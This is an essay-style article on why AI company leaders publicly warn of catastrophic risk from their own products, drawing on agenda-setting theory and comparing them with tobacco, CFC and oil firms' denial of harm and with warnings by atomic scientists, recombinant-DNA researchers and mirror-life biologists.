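# Technology makers who warn of their own product's catastrophic potential, and what such warnings do to political agendas

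## Agenda-setting and why a maker's warning is unusual

A maker's warning is a public statement, by the people who build or sell a technology, that it could cause catastrophic harm. Companies rarely give one and usually play down the harm their products do. CFC, tobacco and oil companies denied for decades that their products did serious harm. But on 30 May 2023, the heads of three leading AI companies publicly agreed that the risk of extinction from AI should be treated as "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*. The Center, a nonprofit, said that people found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that it wanted to make it common knowledge how many experts shared that concern.

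The warnings have since become more specific. According to VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, Amodei asked on 30 November 2026 for mandatory risk assessments, independent audits and a pause of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a new model to develop the next one. Within hours, Altman and OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass people, and Hassabis backed a British call for a global pact. VandeHei and Allen remark that these companies are begging for limits on competition, which most businesses have always fought. They also report that the previous round of appeals, eleven weeks earlier, produced no new laws. David Sacks, who co-chairs the US president's science and technology council, attributes the appeals to big companies wanting rules that startups can't afford.

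So it is puzzling that the companies ask for regulation at all, and that so much attention has produced so little law. Political scientists have spent forty years studying why attention to an issue can fail to produce law.

### How a problem reaches an agenda

Officials could attend to an almost endless list of problems but have time for very few. Agenda-setting is the process by which a problem gets onto their short list, or by which somebody keeps it off. The best-known account is *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), by the American political scientist John Kingdon. According to SuperSummary's guide to the book, Kingdon conducted 247 interviews for it between 1976 and 1979. He was more interested in what comes before a decision than in the decision itself.

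*Multiple streams analysis* (Cairney and Zahariadis, 2016) describes Kingdon's three streams, which run separately most of the time. The problem stream holds conditions that somebody wants officials to treat as a problem. Attention to these conditions shifts suddenly, often after an accident or other "focusing event", though Kingdon thought that even a major event would fade from view unless it reinforced something "already in the back of people's minds". The policy stream holds proposed solutions, which researchers, congressional staff, budget officials and interest groups circulate and revise for years until they look workable, affordable and acceptable to the people who would have to vote for them. The politics stream consists of the national mood, pressure from organised interests, and who holds office. Occasionally the three streams meet and briefly open a window for policy change. People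 who have been waiting with a favourite solution, whom Kingdon called policy entrepreneurs, then try to get it adopted, but most windows close before anyone succeeds.

Officials may give a problem lasting attention only when they know that a solution exists. Even an alarming warning is therefore at a disadvantage if it comes without a proposal, as the 2023 sentence did. Amodei has tried to supply one by calling for audits and waiting periods.

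This gives company heads unusual reach in the model. *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (Signé, 2026) reviews four decades of additions to Kingdon, two of which matter here. The political scientist Åsa Knaggård describes "problem brokers", people who get a condition recognised as a public problem without necessarily offering a remedy, and lists access to policymakers and credibility among their tools. The head of an AI company has plenty of access and, on the subject of AI, considerable credibility. Khanal and colleagues go further and call the big technology companies "super policy entrepreneurs", active in all three streams at once. The companies direct attention to some issues over others, present their own platforms as the solution, and pay for lobbying and research. On that description, a maker's warning gives a company another way to influence policy when it already has too many.

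Kingdon's framework is useful for organising an account of events but rather weak at predicting them. It has been applied hundreds of times, including to the European Union and the United Nations, yet DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis concede in *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity* the old complaint that its users define the same terms differently. Almost any success can look, after the fact, like three streams meeting. The gap between attention and action is the most modest part of the framework and the part that holds up best.

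Kingdon distinguished the governmental agenda, the subjects that officials and those close to them are taking seriously at the moment, from the decision agenda, the smaller set on which they are actually deciding. Later writers have separated the two further. Signé describes a model by Herweg and colleagues with two successive windows. In the first, a problem is matched with a proposal. In the second, politicians have to adopt the proposal, and party numbers and vetoes affect whether they do. Øvald, revising that model in 2024, argues that the first window usually produces only a commitment to do something, which a different set of people must then negotiate into law.

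The autumn of 2026 fits Øvald's version well. Amodei published a first call for oversight on 12 September, and by 29 September the AI companies had signed a voluntary accord at the White House, committing to police themselves. At the end of November there was still no statute, even though the subject had received plenty of attention.

### Why hypothetical catastrophes seldom get there

Unlike a flood or a bridge collapse, an event that has never happened has no victims or photographs. People judge how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind, a habit psychologists call the availability heuristic. Yudkowsky (2008), one of the earliest outside advocates on AI (people who warn of a technology's danger without building or selling it), illustrates it with the letter R. More English words have R in third place than in first, but words that begin with R are easier to recall, so most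 people guess that they are more common. A catastrophe without precedent is the extreme case because there are no examples to recall.

The legal scholar Jonathan Wiener offers a general theory of this neglect in *The Tragedy of the Uncommons* (2016), which adds two further causes. One is mass numbing, the tendency to feel less per victim as the number of victims grows. The other is underdeterrence, which arises because the threat of a lawsuit or penalty deters nobody if the disaster would also destroy the courts. Wiener made part of the argument in a 2005 review of books on catastrophe by Richard Posner and Jared Diamond. When a society overuses timber or fish, prices rise and people have time to adapt, whereas a sudden annihilating event gives no such signal. Officials also have to choose among risks. The lower the probability they are willing to consider, the more scenarios qualify, and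 anyone who takes one seriously will have to explain why the others can wait.

The public doesn't ignore every remote danger. Wiener's review also cites work by Paul Slovic, Elke Weber and others showing that people sometimes overrate rare, dreaded risks and neglect routine ones. But public alarm is a poor substitute for the attention of officials. Signé reports a 2024 study by Schiff which found that social media attention to AI led attention in Congress only when people were discussing AI's economic side, not its ethics.

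Astronomers who warned about asteroids also met ridicule, which they called "the giggle factor". The Los Angeles Times' *Sometimes the Sky Does Fall* defined it as the tendency to snicker at such warnings. The British MP Lembit Öpik gave the House of Commons an example in March 1999, recorded in Hansard (1999), the official record. He had tried to find out which part of the government dealt with asteroid impacts. The Ministry of Defence referred the question to the environment department, which passed it to the Home Office, which suggested Trade and Industry. Öpik's office then tried the parliamentary library, where a librarian, after a silence, asked whether they had thought of contacting the Archbishop of Canterbury.

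The minister who replied to Öpik promised to take the matter seriously, and the government appointed a task force whose report experts abroad admired. By March 2001 the House of Lords was debating the report, in a session reprinted in SpaceRef's *NEO News* (2001). Lord Tanlaw congratulated the science minister on the "political courage" it had taken to get over the "giggle barrier", then spent much of the rest of his speech asking where the money was. In two years asteroids had gone from being a joke to being on the political agenda, but the peers were still waiting for a decision on the telescope. The giggling had not stopped everywhere either. In 2003 an OECD official told Lyman (2003), in *'Giggle factor' is no laughing matter to scientists*, that giggling remained the biggest barrier.

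Asteroids are also an easy case, because they have left craters and astronomers can calculate how often they hit. Officials had no comparable evidence about AI in 2020. Nathan and Hyams (2021), in *Global policymakers and catastrophic risk*, interviewed 16 people who worked on AI or biotechnology policy in the British government, the US Congress, the UN, the European Commission and outside government. Several expected governments to act only after a disaster. One said that talk of global catastrophe "scares" senior leaders, who would find it "too far out", and recommended calling it "tail end risk mitigation". Another, who had left the civil service, hoped that in three to five years they could mention such work to a four-star general without looking like "a doomsday prepper". Sixteen interviews can't establish how policymakers in general think, and Nathan and Hyams don't claim they do. But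 three to five years turned out to be a decent guess, as the extinction statement came out about three years later with the signatures of three company heads.

Several interviewees also pointed to the influence of speeches and articles by well-known figures such as Henry Kissinger. Wiener thought Posner's case for spending money on catastrophic risks was persuasive because nobody expected it from a conservative judge whose school of thought had often cautioned against regulation.

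### Four kinds of speaker

If the messenger matters that much, the phrase "AI experts warn" is too broad, because it covers people who differ in what they know and want.

The company head knows what the firm has built but not yet released, what it plans to train next and what went wrong last month. VandeHei and Allen note that Amodei confirmed in November 2026 that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by six weeks. Nobody outside the company could have supplied that fact. The company head also has the most to gain from favourable rules, impressed investors and a reputation for responsibility, and gets more attention than anyone else. When the four biggest AI laboratories endorsed a slower pace of development within nine hours on 12 September 2026, Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, treated it as a possible turning point for the industry.

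Employees see less of the company than its leaders do, but often in more detail, and they can contradict the boss. They risk their jobs by doing so, and those who own shares could lose money if investors take the warning seriously. They are safer when many of them speak together. *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) reports on a July 2026 letter in which staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta asked the American government for tools to slow AI if needed.

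Departures make news because scientists who have left can speak more freely and have usually given up a salary to do so. Leaving may also bring them an audience, and sometimes a new career. But their knowledge goes out of date, which in this field happens within months. How much they knew when they left also matters. Geoffrey Hinton had been one of Google's leading AI researchers for ten years. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after four months there, warning of a risk to human existence, and Bode (2026), in *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control*, put the words "AI researcher" in quotation marks.

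Outside advocates work from published research and leaked information. They earn nothing when the product sells, but their books, donations and long-built reputations can depend on the danger being real. In September 2026 the news site Zeteo ran an essay by one such advocate, the researcher and author Nate Soares, on how to stop AI from killing humanity. The next day it published a rebuttal, *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World* (Marx 2026). The rebuttal's title is about AI companies, but Soares doesn't have one, so the charge that warnings of doom help sell the product doesn't apply to him.

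Alexander (2026) points out in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* that the heads of the AI companies were giving the same warnings before they had companies, and in some cases before the industry existed. This is good evidence that they didn't invent the danger to sell a product, but much weaker evidence that self-interest hasn't shaped the rules they now propose, since a person can sincerely fear the danger and still prefer rules that suit their company.

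### The terms of the dispute

A warning against interest appears to hurt the person who gives it, so listeners believe it more readily. The harm may not be real, however. Signing a one-sentence warning is close to what economists call cheap talk, a statement that does the speaker no harm whether it is true or false. A costly signal is a statement or act that would be too damaging for someone who did not mean it. Delaying a frontier AI model (one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) by six weeks could be a costly signal, provided that the delay hurts the developer more than the resulting goodwill helps it.

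Critics make three main charges. One is regulatory capture, in which the making or enforcement of regulation is steered to serve the regulated industry instead of the public. Sacks uses that phrase, but describes fixed costs that large laboratories can absorb and small developers cannot. A more exact name for this is raising rivals' costs, which means backing rules that burden competitors more than oneself. Another charge is hype, that warnings of catastrophe are advertising because they imply that the product is very powerful. Serazio (2026) makes this charge in the headline of *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*. A milder form goes back at least to 2024, when Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reported an editor's remark that optimists and doomsayers alike hold a self-serving view of AI's importance.

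The distraction charge is that talk of future catastrophe draws attention away from harms AI does now. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) sets this out as a formal argument and identifies a weak step. Companies in most markets frame debates to suit themselves, so one has to show that talk of extinction caused AI companies to do it. The charge resembles what classic studies of political power called crowding out. As Cairney and Zahariadis describe it, powerful actors keep an important dispute off the agenda by filling the debate with lesser ones. The older industrial method was manufactured doubt, in which a company deliberately tries to make settled evidence of harm look unsettled.

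The charges of advertising, regulatory capture and distraction imply different conduct. A warning can work as advertising whether or not a law passes, but capture requires a law with clauses that favor the company. A company that wanted only a distraction would be content with endless discussion. The dispute about motives is therefore partly about what the companies have done, and that record now covers three and a half years.

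*Setting the AI Agenda* (2024), a study of the Swedish debate, dates the surge of concern about AI to the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, six months before the extinction statement. This raises the question of whether the company heads put extinction on government agendas or whether it would have got there anyway. Another question is why officials believed them after years of laughing at outside advocates who had said much the same. It also matters what harm the warnings have done to the companies, what governments have decided rather than only discussed, and whether a company seeking regulatory capture, sales or a diversion would have behaved any differently from a frightened one.

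## How CFC, tobacco and oil companies denied harm

Tobacco, CFC and oil companies each learned that their product might do serious harm, then spent years telling the public that the evidence was too weak to act on. An official who believes that scientists still disagree about a danger can leave it off the political agenda without defending the choice, so a company can keep it off by prolonging the scientific argument, even without winning it.

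*The science of spin*, a 2021 study of manufactured doubt, gives examples from asbestos, DDT, opioids and American football. Scientists also dispute shaky findings in good faith, so whether a company manufactured doubt depends on what it knew when it spoke. A court has settled that question for tobacco. The evidence against oil companies is also strong, though most of it comes from archives rather than a trial. The case against the CFC makers is weaker, and they behaved rather better than their reputation suggests.

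### Tobacco

On 14 December 1953 the heads of almost all the large American cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York. According to *Conspiring to Fight Science*, a page on a Trinity College website, they agreed that they faced a crisis because the popular press had begun to spread the evidence against cigarettes. They jointly hired a public relations firm. The federal appeals ruling in *United States of America v. Philip Morris USA Inc* (D.C. Circuit, 2009) quotes the firm's planning memorandum, according to which the companies had promised one another not to claim that filters, toasting or extra length made any brand "less likely to cause you-know-what". Rivals normally seek such an advantage, but advertising a safer cigarette would have implied that cigarettes were unsafe.

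On 4 January 1954 the tobacco companies announced a joint research body, the Tobacco Industry Research Committee. Its *A Frank Statement To Cigarette Smokers* (1954) ran as a full-page advertisement in more than 400 newspapers, aimed at an estimated 43 million Americans. In calm language, the companies acknowledged that doctors of professional standing had done the recent experiments on mice, but said that nobody had proved that smoking caused lung cancer, that the authorities disagreed about the cause, and that the statistics could equally well link the disease to many other aspects of modern life. They promised to pay for research and called people's health "paramount to every other consideration in our business".

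By then the companies had documented many known carcinogens in cigarette smoke, according to trial findings set out in *Philip Morris USA Inc. v. United States*, the Department of Justice's 2010 brief to the Supreme Court. Their presence doesn't quite prove that smoking causes cancer, and one could defend the advertisement as of January 1954. But the companies kept to the same position for more than forty years while their own research made it steadily harder to defend. In a July 1963 memo, Addison Yeaman, general counsel of the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson, assessed how much a coming report by the US Surgeon General might damage the industry. He also wrote that nicotine was addictive and that the company was in the business of selling it. Frontline's *Addison Yeaman Memo* treats the memo as evidence that top executives knew of the dangers of smoking by then.

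The tobacco companies made much of their case through organisations they had set up together. According to the Department of Justice, they paid more than $600 million to the Tobacco Institute, which denied any link between smoking and disease for four decades. The Tobacco Industry Research Committee, later renamed the Council for Tobacco Research, funded scientific studies. Company lawyers directed some of the research programmes, and the industry cited the results as if they were disinterested. A third body, the Center for Indoor Air Research, published influential papers on secondhand smoke that did not disclose its connection to the industry. An official looking into the matter would have found several seemingly independent sources of doubt.

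Tobacco companies may not have invented these methods. According to *Sugar Industry Influence on the Scientific Agenda*, TIRC's associate scientific director, Robert Hockett, came from the Sugar Research Foundation, which sugar companies had founded in 1943 to pay for research that supported their position. *The sugar industry's efforts to manipulate research on fluoride effectiveness and toxicity*, a 2025 history, argues that the sugar industry devised many of the techniques that other writers credit to tobacco companies. Hockett's hiring makes this plausible but doesn't show how much he brought with him.

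Denial also shaped what the government did once smoking had reached its agenda. Around 1970 the National Cancer Institute invited tobacco company representatives to help plan a smoking programme, because it assumed they wanted safer cigarettes and knew how to make them. The programme's main goal became a less hazardous cigarette. Officials now took smoking seriously, but they had defined the problem in a way that left cigarettes on sale.

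The most famous sentence in the tobacco archive, "Doubt is our product", comes from a 1969 Brown & Williamson proposal. Its author wanted to print arguments about smoking and health inside cigarette advertisements, and explained that doubt was the best way to compete with the "body of fact" in the public's mind. SourceWatch's *Smoking and Health Proposal* makes an educated guess that the author was Robert Pittman, a brand marketing supervisor. The company produced such advertisements for its Kool brand and tested them on focus groups. Although people usually read the sentence as a confession, the proposal is excellent evidence of the company's method but rather poor evidence that its author was lying. A neighbouring document in the archive lists the project's objectives, and whoever wrote it may well have believed the first, which is to rid millions of people of "the false conviction" that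 smoking causes lung cancer.

In April 1994 the heads of seven tobacco companies testified under oath before a House subcommittee. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) was considering whether to regulate cigarettes as a drug, which depended largely on whether nicotine was addictive and whether companies controlled the dose. In the transcript published as Frontline's *Nicotine and Tobacco*, William Campbell of Philip Morris testified that smoking was not addictive. He pointed to 40 million Americans who had quit, and asked whether coffee drinkers were drug addicts too. James Johnston of R.J. Reynolds said the real issue was whether to outlaw cigarettes, which few members of Congress wanted to consider. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Tobacco Deal Caught in Snag*, all seven said they did not believe nicotine was addictive, and secret documents began to leak almost immediately. Nautilus'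 *When Tobacco Execs Finally Admitted That Smoking Kills* dates the first acknowledgement under oath to 1998.

A settlement with the states that year dissolved the Tobacco Institute, the Council for Tobacco Research and the Center for Indoor Air Research, as *Seeking to be seen as legitimate members of the scientific community* notes. The federal government also sued the tobacco companies under a law against racketeering. The trial lasted nine months, with 84 live witnesses and almost 14,000 exhibits. In 2006 the judge found that the companies had committed fraud since the 1950s by falsely denying that smoking causes disease, that nicotine is addictive and that they manipulated its delivery. The judge also found that they had suppressed research, partly to limit their liability in court, but ruled that the government had failed to prove they deliberately held back feasible designs for a less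 hazardous cigarette. On appeal, the companies' lawyer said they disagreed with the findings of fact but were not challenging any of them, and the D.C. Circuit upheld most of the judgment.

Congress gave the FDA authority over cigarettes in 2009, 55 years after the Frank Statement. Denial can't account for all of that delay, because tens of millions of American voters smoked and senators from tobacco-growing states had reason to protect the industry. But a senior Philip Morris executive explained that the industry's strategy was meant to give smokers "a psychological crutch" to keep smoking, and those who did had a reason to oppose regulation.

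### CFCs

CFCs propelled the contents of spray cans and cooled refrigerators. Manufacturers liked them because they were stable, nontoxic and nonflammable. In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued in *Nature* that this stability was a problem. Almost nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks CFCs down, so they drift up into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light splits off their chlorine. A single chlorine atom can then destroy many thousands of molecules of ozone, the gas that shields living things from most of the sun's ultraviolet radiation. Molina and Rowland based this prediction on chemistry, and nobody had yet measured any ozone loss.

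DuPont, the largest CFC producer, promised Congress, and newspaper readers in 1975, that it would stop making the chemicals if reputable evidence showed that they were endangering health by depleting the ozone layer. But DuPont would decide for itself when the evidence was reputable. Until then, critics had to supply the proof, as they did with cigarettes.

CFC makers' denials didn't keep ozone off the political agenda. Many Americans stopped buying aerosols, and in 1978 federal agencies banned most uses of CFCs in spray cans. The companies resisted harder when regulators turned to refrigeration, foam and solvents. In 1980 the Environmental Protection Agency proposed to limit total American production, and producers and their industrial customers formed the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy to oppose it. The Alliance argued that the science did not justify more limits and that the United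 States should not act alone. The Reagan administration let the proposal lapse, and DuPont wound down its search for substitutes.

Some of the doubt about CFCs was genuine. The US National Academy of Sciences put the eventual ozone loss at about 16 percent in 1979 but at only 2 to 4 percent in 1984, after chemists had revised their figures for the reactions involved. A company could honestly have concluded from those reports that the danger was shrinking. Then, in May 1985, British scientists reported that springtime ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen by roughly 40 percent, which no model had predicted. DuPont endorsed international limits in 1986, and governments signed the Montreal Protocol the next year. The treaty came thirteen years after scientists first proposed that CFCs destroy ozone, which was quick compared with the response to tobacco. No one has produced internal DuPont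 documents on ozone comparable to the tobacco archive.

### Oil

In 1954, twenty years before Molina and Rowland published their warning about CFCs, scientists at the California Institute of Technology told the American Petroleum Institute (API), the oil industry's main trade association, that fossil fuels were probably causing carbon dioxide to build up in the atmosphere. In *Early oil industry knowledge of CO2 and global warming* (2018), the historian Benjamin Franta drew on a speech that the API's president, Frank Ikard, gave to its annual meeting in 1965. Citing a new report by President Johnson's science advisers, Ikard told the meeting that burning coal, oil and gas might markedly change the climate by 2000. He said there was still time to prevent the catastrophic consequences of pollution, "but time is running out" (quoted in The Conversation, *What Big Oil knew about climate change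 in its own words*).

Ikard said this to the API's members and not at a press conference, so it was not a maker's warning. Three years later, the API's consultants advised it that carbon dioxide deserved as much concern as smog and soot, according to Inside Climate News' *CO2's Role in Global Warming Has Been on the Oil Industry's Radar*. The French company Total came closer to telling outsiders when its company magazine ran a 1971 article that called the prospect of warming "quite worrying" and its catastrophic consequences "easy to imagine" (quoted in Franta's *How the Most Important Fact of Global Warming Has Been Obscured*).

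Exxon then studied the subject in detail. In 1977 its scientist James Black told the management committee that doubling atmospheric carbon dioxide would warm most of the earth by 2 to 3°C. Two years later a planning engineer, Steve Knisely, calculated that the world could use only about a fifth of its recoverable fossil fuel before the concentration doubled. He expected the concentration to reach 400 parts per million, with noticeable warming, around 2010, and it passed that level in 2013. In 1981 a manager, Roger Cohen, wrote that the effects of Exxon's long-term plans could be "catastrophic" for a substantial fraction of humanity. In 1982 Exxon circulated a 40-page report on climate change widely among its managers but marked it not for distribution outside the company.

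*Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, 2023) compared the company's forecasts with the warming that followed. Between 63 and 83 percent of the projections its scientists reported from 1977 to 2003 proved accurate. On average they projected 0.20 ± 0.04°C of warming per decade, which matches the independent projections of the time. Academic and government scientists were publishing equally good forecasts, so politicians didn't need Exxon's files to learn the truth, and the secrecy shouldn't be exaggerated. But the industry's later public doubts contradicted what Exxon's own scientists were finding.

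Those doubts were evident by 1980, when the API called on governments to triple coal production. That year it also published a reassuring account of the carbon dioxide problem and, as Franta shows, falsely attributed the reassuring view to the astronomer Carl Sagan. The organised campaign started later and was partly influenced by the regulation of ozone-depleting chemicals. In 1990 an international oil industry association sent its members a strategy document in which Duane LeVine of Exxon warned that governments would soon try to control fossil fuels as they had just controlled those chemicals. He recommended stressing the uncertainties, calling for more research, describing controls as ruinously expensive, and promoting remedies such as efficiency and natural gas that would keep the business intact.

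The fossil fuel industry created the Global Climate Coalition in 1989, and the group lobbied against climate treaties and clean energy laws through the 1990s. Its chairman, William O'Keefe, also an API executive, wrote in the Washington Post in 1997 that climate scientists did not say that burning fossil fuels was steadily warming the earth. Around 1998 the big companies began to drop outright denial and present themselves as partners in solving the problem. Franta counts four mentions of fossil fuels in the 1992 UN climate convention, all meant to protect the fuels' continued use. No UN climate conference called on countries to move away from fossil fuels until December 2023, 58 years after Ikard's speech.

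Franta writes as a critic of the industry, and the documents cannot show that LeVine's strategy ensured that controls would stall, as he claims. They prove intention and great effort, but the world ran on coal, oil and gas, and giving them up would have been difficult even if Exxon had published everything. The courts have not settled the matter as they did for tobacco. New York's attorney general took Exxon to trial in 2019 and lost, but that case concerned what the company had told investors about future climate costs, not what it had told the public about the science.

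### Why AI companies had less reason to deny

The heads of AI companies were in a different position in 2023, and some of their apparent candour may simply reflect that.

| | Cigarettes, 1954 | CFCs, 1974 | Fossil fuels, 1989 | AI, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Had the harm occurred? | Yes, smokers were dying | Not measurably | Warming had begun | No catastrophe had |
| Could outsiders measure it? | Yes, in death rates and experiments | Not until 1985 | Yes, in temperature records | No agreed method existed |
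| Was the business mature and profitable? | Yes, and it was most of what the firms sold | Yes, but a small part of DuPont | Yes, and it was most of what the firms sold | New; OpenAI and Anthropic were losing money |
| Was there a substitute? | None the firms wanted to sell | Possible but dearer | Yes, mostly from other firms | None, though nobody was asking for one |

The timing of the harm matters most because it affects who can sue. If a cigarette company had admitted harm in 1954, people who were already ill, or their families, could have sued. Nobody can sue over an extinction that hasn't happened, and the extinction statement mentioned no past injuries that a plaintiff could cite.

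The remedy AI companies asked for would also have cost them less. Tobacco and oil companies would have had to sell much less of their main product to solve the problem of smoking or warming. DuPont gave way first partly because it could hope to sell a replacement for CFCs. AI companies were asking for oversight of a product that would stay on the market, and they had hardly begun to earn money from it. The leaders of three rival AI companies also signed the same sentence on the same day, which made sure that none of them lost customers to a competitor who kept quiet. Tobacco executives had likewise agreed on a common line in 1953, because one company's honesty would have exposed the rest.

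Companies rarely need to deny a danger that outsiders can't measure. The cigarette makers met at the Plaza because other people's evidence had reached the newspapers, and the Global Climate Coalition formed when governments were already negotiating. An AI company in early 2023 faced no comparable body of evidence. Anyone who wanted to play down the danger could truthfully say that nobody knew, without having to manufacture doubt.

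This explains why the AI companies didn't create a Tobacco Institute, but not why they issued warnings in 2023, when they could easily have stayed silent. The oil industry in 1965 is a better comparison, because the catastrophe lay decades ahead and no one could sue over it. Ikard told his members about the danger, but the public heard nothing. The comparison is imperfect, since oil was already very profitable, but it suggests that a distant, unmeasured harm doesn't by itself make a company speak publicly.

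Not every AI company gave a warning. Meta was developing the same technology in the same market, but its chief executive did not sign. In June 2023 its chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, called the fear that AI would take over the world "preposterously ridiculous". Meta already had a very profitable business to protect, but so did Google, whose AI chief signed. Much of the remaining difference is probably due to what particular people believed. The tobacco presidents of 1953 had taken over companies whose product was already killing people, though no one could prove it yet, whereas several heads of AI companies had worried about AI before they had anything to sell. Their circumstances made it easier to give a warning, but they more likely gave one because of their convictions.

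If circumstances were all that mattered, the warnings should have faded as the companies grew and had more to lose. But in November 2026 Amodei was still asking for rules that would delay Anthropic's own models. AI companies respond more like the older industries when someone alleges a particular injury that has already happened. In August 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old who had killed himself sued OpenAI over his conversations with ChatGPT. OpenAI, which had warned of human extinction, denied responsibility and argued that the boy's own misuse of ChatGPT had contributed to his death. Defending a lawsuit is still far less serious than carrying out a forty-year fraud.

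## Makers who warned or asked for rules before the AI companies did

Physicists raised an alarm about their own work in 1945, and molecular biologists did so in 1974, before the heads of the AI companies did. Synthetic biologists raised one in 2024. Officials responded within about two years each time. DuPont, Philip Morris and the agricultural firm Monsanto asked for government rules on their own products, but none of them told the public that those products might cause a catastrophe.

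### The atomic scientists

On 11 June 1945, five weeks before the first atomic test, seven scientists at the Manhattan Project's Chicago laboratory finished a secret report on the bomb they were helping to build. The Nobel laureate James Franck chaired the group, which included Leo Szilard, who had urged the American government to start the work. In *The Franck Report*, Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945) described themselves as a few citizens who knew of a grave danger "of which the rest of mankind is unaware". They wrote that scientists had once been able to disclaim responsibility for how their discoveries were used, but could not do so now because this discovery was too dangerous.

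The Franck Report argued that secrecy would protect the United States for only a few years, because physicists abroad already knew the basic facts. It predicted that an arms race would begin no later than the morning after the first bomb, and that other countries might need three or four years to overcome the American lead. (The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima.) If the United States used the bomb on Japan without warning, the report argued, it would struggle to persuade anyone that it wanted such weapons abolished. The report therefore proposed showing the bomb first to representatives of the United Nations, in a desert or on a barren island. For the longer term, it outlined two kinds of international control. Inspectors could ration uranium ore so tightly that no country could make explosives from it, or they could allow unlimited production and track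 every pound mined.

Franck and colleagues also expected people to ask why the scientists who had started work on the atomic bomb were now reluctant to use it. They answered that they had hurried because they feared Germany would build it first.

The seven had nothing to sell, and publishing their views would have exposed them to prosecution under the Espionage Act. The government dropped two bombs in August without a demonstration, and the public could not read the report until 1946, after army censors had cut it. Because the report was addressed to officials, it was not a maker's warning in the full sense. Scientists from the project's laboratories gave that kind of public warning after Hiroshima, when they formed a federation, gave speeches and lobbied Congress.

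On 24 January 1946 the UN General Assembly passed its first resolution, which set up a commission to propose ways of eliminating atomic weapons from national arsenals. The Assembly acted this quickly mostly because two cities had been destroyed and the American, British and Soviet foreign ministers had agreed on the plan in Moscow the month before; the scientists had less to do with it. The commission soon reached deadlock, because the United States wanted international inspection in place before it gave up its bombs and the Soviet Union wanted the bombs eliminated first. The scientists had a clearer effect in the United States, where they helped to defeat a bill that would have given the military a large role in atomic energy. The 1946 law put a civilian commission in charge, and that commission went on to build many more bombs.

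### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s Janet Mertz, a Stanford graduate student, told the virus researcher Robert Pollack that she and her adviser, Paul Berg, planned to put genes from a monkey virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus could cause cancer in rodents. According to *Biotechnology Food* (Eichenwald, Kolata and Petersen, 2001), Pollack was horrified, wanted the project stopped at once, and got into a shouting match with Berg.

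Berg was persuaded and put off the experiment. In July 1974 he and ten colleagues published a letter in *Science* that asked researchers everywhere to postpone certain kinds of gene-splicing until someone had assessed the hazards. The letter also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, to consider writing guidelines. Some of the signatories had invented the technique, so they were asking for a pause in their own work and risked letting less cautious rivals overtake them.

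Geneticists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975 to decide which experiments could resume, and under what precautions. In *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* (Ornes, 2026), the historian Luis Campos says that Nobel laureates argued on both sides, hardly anyone discussed the people the technology might affect, and the participants started on guidelines only after lawyers raised liability. His account is less flattering than the common view of the meeting, which is often held up as a model of scientists governing themselves. In June 1976 the NIH issued rules that sorted experiments by risk and set a level of laboratory containment for each class.

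Those rules bound only the laboratories that took federal money. In 1977 Congress considered several bills to extend controls to everyone, including companies, and many of the scientists who had called for caution lobbied against the bills. They argued that the danger now looked smaller than they had feared and that a statute would be hard to revise. None of the bills passed. The scientists had an interest in the outcome. They preferred rules written by the agency that knew and funded them, and at least one signatory of the 1974 letter, Herbert Boyer, had by then co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech.

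They were also right about the evidence. Added genes usually weakened the bacteria, and ordinary microbes then crowded them out. By the mid-1980s the NIH had dropped most of its restrictions, and even Pollack was satisfied. The alarm had been excessive, but because the controls were funding conditions, officials could loosen them as the results came in. The framework is still in place decades after the fear faded. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026), issued in August, proposes to replace it with a policy that covers all biohazards and removes some of the paperwork for low-risk research.

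### Mirror life

Many molecules in living things are either left- or right-handed, like gloves. Proteins use left-handed building blocks, and DNA uses right-handed sugars. Nobody has made a mirror bacterium, which would be built entirely from the reversed versions. It might escape both the viruses that kill ordinary bacteria and the immune systems of people, animals and plants, which recognise invaders largely by shape.

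In February 2019 about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists, but no immunologists, met in Virginia to suggest ambitious projects to the US National Science Foundation. Mirror bacteria were among their favourites. John Glass, one of the participants, told Ornes that everybody had thought the idea was cool. The foundation paid for early work, and another biologist, Kate Adamala, shared the grant.

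The doubts came from outside the field. Also in 2019, the charitable funder Open Philanthropy began to support research on such risks by Kevin Esvelt, an MIT biologist who did not make mirror molecules. Over dinner in February 2022, Esvelt told the Stanford microbiologist David Relman about his worry, hoping to hear that it was mistaken. Relman then asked ecologists and immunologists to find a flaw in the reasoning, and they couldn't. By 2024 Adamala and Glass had both changed their minds. Glass described feeling ill at the thought that 20 years of work might lead to a catastrophe. That December they were among a group of scientists who argued in *Science* that nobody should create mirror organisms without compelling evidence of safety. A 299-page technical report accompanied the article. Asimov Press' *The Dangers of Mirrored Life* puts the group at more than 30 scientists from ten countries.

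Chemists at Purdue University had pointed out the same danger in 1992, and no one had taken it up. Researchers were nowhere near making a mirror cell then, so this case doesn't show whether the later warning was taken up because it came from people who had worked towards making one or because the technology was closer.

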